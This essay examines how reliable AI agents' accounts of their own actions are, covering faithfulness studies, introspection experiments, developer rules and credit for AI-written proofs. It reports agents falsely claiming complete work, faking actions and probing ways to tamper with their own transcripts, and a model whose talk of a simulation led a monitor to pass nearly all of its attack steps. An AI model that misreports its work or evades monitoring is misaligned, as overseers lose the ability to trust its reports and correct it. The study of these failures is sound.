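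For the fourth kind of test, researchers examined the model's internal activity, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, which turns that activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description indicated that they were real. This might mean the model had doubts it never wrote down. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the part of the tool that writes the descriptions is a language model, first trained on another model's summaries of what a model would be thinking. The descriptions are therefore also interpretations, and Anthropic calls these results inconclusive.

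Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed", but it didn't find that Mythos 5 was knowingly lying. The reruns are the most useful of the four tests because they measure what the model does when the evidence changes, without relying on its answers. But Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because its researchers have more experience interpreting them.

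### Whether stated reasoning matches the real causes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this looks like better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers test this reasoning by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that an expert prefers answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

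A model's stated reasoning is often not faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had used a hint mentioned it in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study by Young, which tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that between 39.7% and 89.9% of their reasoning was faithful. The range is wide partly because, as *Lie to Me* (2026) reports, faithfulness depends on the combination of model and task. An investigator therefore can't apply one study's rate to another model's account of an accident.

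*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that agents' explanations also become less informative when a goal conflicts with a safety rule. Agents under little pressure tend to cite the rule as a reason for what they do, but as the pressure grows they tend to justify whatever lets them finish the task, much as Mythos 5 did.

Models' general descriptions of their own habits are no more dependable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically respond after making a mistake, and they chose explicit admission in 96.4% of their answers. In actual tasks, they explicitly admitted mistakes in 22.9% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model that admits most of its mistakes could correctly choose that answer every time. But explicit admission was the most common behaviour for only one of the 14 models.

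### What models can detect about themselves

Models may still have some access to their internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by adding the activity pattern for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought and what it was about.

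Lindsey counts a self-report as introspection only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is accurate.
2. It depends on the internal state, so that a different state would produce a different report.
3. The model did not work it out by reading its own earlier output.
4. The model registered the state internally before describing it, and did not just blurt it out.

A model that correctly calls itself a language model because its developer trained it to say so meets the first condition but not the second. Lindsey did not test the fourth condition directly.

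Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the added concept about 20% of the time. They also described how the thought felt, for instance as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that they may have made up these details.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears directly on confessions. Researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But when they also added the concept of bread to its earlier internal activity, it accepted the word as intentional. Claude's answers evidently drew on its internal activity, but the researchers could make it claim a choice it had never made.

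Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found higher scores on a simpler task. They tampered with the internal processing of three small open models at one of ten positions in a text, then asked the models which position it was. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. However, these averages cover only the concepts that each model located best, and the models sometimes reported tampering when there was none.

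In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that a model is introspecting just because it detects a change in its internal state. They added trials in which the written prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without internal tampering. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials, even though the researchers had told them to distinguish it from the prompt's influence. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

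Singh and colleagues' objection is a good one, but it doesn't rule out every kind of access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed. For an accident investigator, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because these experiments tested whether models could detect something that researchers had planted. Explaining why an agent deleted a database is much harder, and a 20% success rate on the easier task gives little reason to trust the explanation. (People are not always better. Singh and colleagues cite psychological research showing that humans often make up explanations for their own behaviour.)

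### Reports of work that agents did not do

Agents often make incorrect statements about their own actions, even though these should be the easiest statements for a model to get right, because an agent can usually check its own record of what it did.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by giving them sets of files to review and asking them to report how they had done the review. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file, then compared the agent's report with the record of what it had opened.

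| What happened | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32.1% |
| It missed some and said so | 13.3% |
| It missed some and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| It missed some but claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

When agents left a review incomplete, 80.4% of their reports were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than those in everyday work.

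Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real sessions between programmers and agents. Of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went further than the record supported. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, the most common problem was overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database, but its code discarded every instruction meant to create the missing tables. The user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

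Reports can also mislead by omission. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report reverted to describing that plan. A manager who reads only the report may therefore learn least about the sessions where the agent departed furthest from its plan, which most need checking.

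Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that sound complete, though they didn't test this. OpenAI blamed a similar fault in its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

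### Which statements an investigator can check

An investigator can check a model's statements about its actions against the log, and software can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same underlying model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

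The agent must not be able to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that, in the OpenAI incident, some agents tested ways to tamper with their own transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions.

It also helps to look at a model's actions before reading its reasons for them. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which uses Claude, on the record of Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the model's reasoning was removed from the record, but only about 1% when it was included, because the talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless.

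Statements about motives and beliefs are much weaker evidence, but they can suggest what to test. Suppose the refund agent says it applied the 90-day period to every purchase because the policy was ambiguous. The log can show that it did this, but not why. The shop could clarify the policy and rerun the same requests in a test copy. If the mistakes disappeared, the wording was probably one cause, and if they continued, the agent's explanation was probably wrong.

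A model's statements about its feelings are even weaker evidence, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model has feelings. If the refund agent added that it regretted the makers' losses, the shop would learn nothing about what went wrong.

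## How a model should describe its part in an outcome

Developers can use logs to check a model's account of what it did but not of what it felt, so they have good reason to train their models to report their actions fully and claim little about their feelings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published rules for their models' behaviour, but the rules differ in how much a model should explain after something goes wrong.

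### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic wrote the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read. Under this document, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if a deployer has given it another name and personality. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. The ban on deception includes true statements chosen to mislead. The refund shop's press office would break that rule if it blamed only "a configuration error by our staff". Staff did make that error, but blaming it alone would be misleading.

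OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) has similar rules. A model should volunteer information about actions that could be costly or that a user might find surprising, and should normally admit mistakes it knows about. Users can relax some of these rules, for example by asking the model to play a human character. The *Model Spec* also sets out a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from the business that builds a product on the model, and from the user. The ranking is meant to settle which instruction the model should follow, but a model could also use it after an accident to report who had told it what.

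Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct focuses on control and bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rule against hiding reasoning would give investigators more to examine, though a model's written reasoning often omits what caused its answer.

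The companies disagree more about what a model should say about its own nature. Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude because it expects a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts. It also admits, in a passage that The Decoder quotes, that "we don't fully understand what Claude is". OpenAI tells its models not to claim confidently that they are or aren't conscious.

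Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI models, wants a stricter rule under which AI would present itself only as AI and never claim feelings such as shame or guilt. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, he argues that developers could soon build a system that convincingly imitates consciousness without being conscious.

The law requires much less than any of these rules. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, a company that provides an AI system for talking to people must design it so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. California forbids using an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must disclose this to any consumer who clearly asks.

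These duties require companies to disclose that a system is an AI, but not what it has done. Even if the refund shop told every customer that they were dealing with an AI, the makers would still not know why money had left their balances.

### Three positions on wording

Some people want a model to describe itself as a tool and avoid phrases like "I decided". Willison (2026) quotes Suleyman's warning that "we should not treat models as though they have feelings, preferences, rights". Wasserziehr worried that describing AI in human terms helps its creators dodge responsibility. *Deconstruct* (2026), a critical commentary on Anthropic's constitution, applies that worry to the constitution, arguing that writing about Claude becoming virtuous draws attention away from the Anthropic employees who choose Claude's values.

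Others want a model to describe itself as an agent and take responsibility for what it did. Anthropic leans this way, asking Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety. The practical reason is that if a model blames its settings, people may not fix the model's own faults. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, criticised an earlier version of OpenAI's rules for its "implicit assumption that we are only dealing with tools".

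A model could instead report its action in the first person and name who set the goal, who gave permission and who approved the step, much as Medsker and Virmani want incident reports to do. This takes more words than the other two approaches, and the model has to know who made those decisions.

### What the refund agent would say

Suppose the refund shop's manager finds the $40,000 loss on the fifth day and asks the agent what happened. Models trained to follow the different positions might answer as follows.

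| Position | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tool language | "This tool applies the settings that staff give it. The approval setting was missing, so incorrect refunds of $40,000 went out." |
| Agent language | "I decided to let customers return anything for 90 days. I gave away $40,000. I take full responsibility and I am deeply sorry." |
| First person, with the people named | "I paid 120 refunds, worth $40,000, that customers were not due. You told me to settle returns, an engineer let me pay up to $500 without approval, and nobody checked." |

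The tool statement is false in two places. No setting required the agent to apply the 90-day period to every purchase, and the missing approval step explains only the 80 larger refunds, worth $36,000, because the 40 refunds of $100 never needed approval. The statement puts nearly all the blame on the engineer, and a shop that relied on it might restore the approval step but keep paying the smaller refunds. Its advantage is that it does not imply anything about whether the agent has a mind.

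The agent statement describes the cause more accurately but goes too far. "I decided to let customers" suggests that the agent understood the 30-day limit and chose to ignore it, when the evidence fits a misreading just as well. "Full responsibility" is false, because the agent can't repay the makers and people made four of the five choices that led to the loss. Nothing supports "deeply sorry". The statement could also lead people to blame the manager too little, since Carro and Lagnado's readers blamed a user much less when the AI had chosen the harmful step.

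The last statement leaves out the misreading, which was the agent's own contribution, even though it sounds the most factual. The agent probably can't see who changed its settings, and "an engineer let me" makes an oversight sound deliberate. It also can't know whether anyone looked at the totals. The agent would make the engineer a moral crumple zone by listing other people's failures and omitting its own. Naming the people involved makes an account fairer only if the model has evidence of what each of them did.

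A better statement would keep to what the agent can read and admit what it can't:

> You told me some refunds were wrong, so I compared my payment log with the returns policy. Over the past five days I paid 120 refunds, worth $40,000, that customers were not due. I gave every purchase the 90-day return period meant for the November sale, but most purchases have only 30 days. My instructions were to settle requests under that policy. My settings let me pay up to $500 without approval, and 80 of these refunds were above $200. I can't see who chose the settings or whether anyone meant larger refunds to need approval. I don't know why I misread the policy, and I could do it again, so I recommend pausing me before I settle more requests. Whoever manages my settings can add an approval step, and staff can test a clearer policy on copies of these requests. The attached list shows how much each maker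 lost, so the shop can repay them.

The manager can check the action against the payment log, the instruction against the written policy, and the permission against the settings. The agent gives no motive, because it would only be guessing, but it suggests a test that could help find the cause. It also tells the manager what to do in the next five minutes, which matters more than an apology while the agent is still running.

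The model should also use "I" carefully. If a new copy of the model answers the manager's question, its only information about the payments comes from the log, so "the log shows that this agent paid" would be more accurate. A shop that dislikes the first person could use "this agent" throughout without any loss. Hou and colleagues' experiment suggests that such changes in wording have little effect on whom people hold responsible, so it matters more that the statement includes the misreading and the $500 limit.

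Claiming feelings is different from using the word "I". Pauketat and colleagues found that people who read that an AI is sentient also tend to think it more autonomous, so "I am deeply sorry" could make the agent seem more independent than it was. The manager can apologise to the makers and can also change the settings.

The agent should tell a maker less than it tells the manager. A maker needs to know how much money left the account, that an AI agent paid it out by mistake, and whom to contact. The shop may want to keep its settings and its employees' names private. Anthropic and OpenAI allow a model to keep these details confidential, but not to mislead people about them. The agent could therefore refer the maker to the shop for an explanation, but it couldn't claim that the refunds met the policy.

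The shop still has to give its own account, because only the shop knows that the engineer left out the approval step and that the manager's checks were weekly. If it published only the agent's statement, readers would learn about the misreading and the limit but not about those decisions.

### Credit for a proof

People may want a model to take the blame for an accident, but they may want to claim a discovery for themselves. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator (a rule that transforms the points of a space) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must keep some smaller, nonzero closed subspace within itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that doesn't.

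*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how Anthropic divided the credit. Anthropic credits an internal research version of Claude with the paper and a computer-checkable version of the proof, and its own researchers with reading the argument, confirming it and improving the presentation. The auditors rebuilt the computer proof and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. They also confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had found counterexamples on Banach spaces, a wider class, in the 1980s, but the Hilbert-space question had remained open.

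These checks establish that the theorem is true but not how the work was divided, because a proof checker examines only the steps of an argument. On Anthropic's account, Claude's signature fairly describes where the main idea came from. But it leaves out the researchers, and a reader can't tell from it who chose the problem, how many attempts failed, or whether anyone gave the model a hint.

Anthropic published much more of that history for an earlier result. According to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member challenged an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The model failed, but it improved a lower bound on the fraction of these zeros that obey the hypothesis. It initially expressed doubt about its result and reached it only "after some encouraging prompts".

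Those prompts could have just told Claude to keep going, or they could have contained mathematical ideas. Readers can check, because Anthropic published detailed transcripts and Claude's explanation of how it got the result. If the two conflict, the transcripts are the better evidence. Anthropic also wrote that Claude "was surprised by its own finding". The transcripts can show that Claude wrote sceptical comments, but not that it was surprised.

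*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain basic problems. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow roughly as the square of the list's length, and the paper lowers that exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Both named authors are human, but an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. Vassilevska Williams explained this in a note on the write-up, but someone who saw only the two names would greatly underestimate what the model did.

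Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved the argument itself, whereas Anthropic's researchers, by the audit's description, mainly confirmed an argument and made it easier to read. That difference in mathematical contribution is a reasonable ground for signing one paper and not the other.

Authors also have to answer for a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. If a reader finds a gap in a paper, someone has to reply and correct it. If only Claude signs the paper, the reader doesn't know which person to ask. Quanta Magazine reported on another result from August 2026. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a solution to a long-standing problem about the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The Stanford mathematician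 Mohammed Abouzaid criticised the paper as very poorly written. Alpöge can respond to that criticism whether he or Claude chose the wording.

News reports are a poor guide to how a person and a model divided the work. The headline of Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* credits AI with refuting the Jacobian conjecture, but the text says that Alpöge used Claude to find the counterexample. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a mathematician working "with the help of" Claude. These phrases don't show whether the model did more of the work in one case than in the other.

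Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) proposes a more systematic label, with a letter for the division of work (H for mainly human, C for collaboration, A for essentially autonomous) and a number from 0 to 4 for the importance of the result. It also suggests publishing a "human-AI interaction card" with the main prompts and outputs. The invariant subspace paper would probably be labeled A if nobody gave the model mathematical hints. The 3SUM paper is harder to classify because the model's original proof might qualify as A, while the published version is a collaboration.

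One letter can't describe both stages, so a credit note should list them separately. For the October paper, the note could read, "An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified it, strengthened the result, and are responsible for the paper." For the December paper, it could read, "An internal version of Claude found the counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the proof and improved the presentation." Anthropic would also need to say who set the problem, what help the model received, and which researcher will answer questions.

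### When the developer trains the account

A developer that writes the rules for how a model describes itself can also train the model to do so in ways that suit the developer. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* reports that Suleyman suggested Claude may have absorbed ideas about itself because Anthropic wrote them into its instructions. Suleyman works for a competitor, but Anthropic concedes much of the point. It writes in Claude's constitution that it doesn't treat Claude's reports about consciousness as evidence, because training has shaped them.

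The same worry applies to accidents. A developer could train its models to identify a customer's bad settings more readily than a fault in the model. This could also happen unintentionally, because people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer explanations that make the product look reliable.

An account can be flattering without sounding like boasting. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent's confession attracted more attention than the access key, and a developer might gain from a model that apologises so well that people stop asking how it was trained. Describing a model as a tool can also protect a product, as Amazon's phrase "user error" did. In mathematics, a paper signed by Claude is an advertisement for it. Each of the three positions could suit a developer in some cases, so choosing one won't solve the problem.

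Publishing the rules helps a little, because outsiders can compare them with what the model does. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the system cards it publishes with new models. Notes on the rules, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, describe evaluations Anthropic has released of how well Claude follows them. But Anthropic designs those evaluations and can rewrite the rules. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the company doesn't say who has to approve a change.

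An outside tester could measure the bias by staging 300 accidents in a harmless copy of a system, with 100 caused by a flaw in the model, 100 by the deployer's settings and 100 by the user's instructions. The logs would have to show each cause equally clearly. If the model identified the deployer's mistake in 90 cases and the user's in 88, but its own flaw in only 50, its accounts would favour the developer. The tester could also give the same logs to a rival company's model. If that model found the flaw in 85 cases, the logs were clear enough, and the first model's training would be the most likely explanation for the gap.

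Until someone runs such tests, a manager can protect the shop by relying only on the parts of the agent's statement that the shop's own records support. For example, the developer may have trained the agent to say "the policy was ambiguous" when "I misread the policy" would be more accurate. The manager can read the policy to check whether it was ambiguous.
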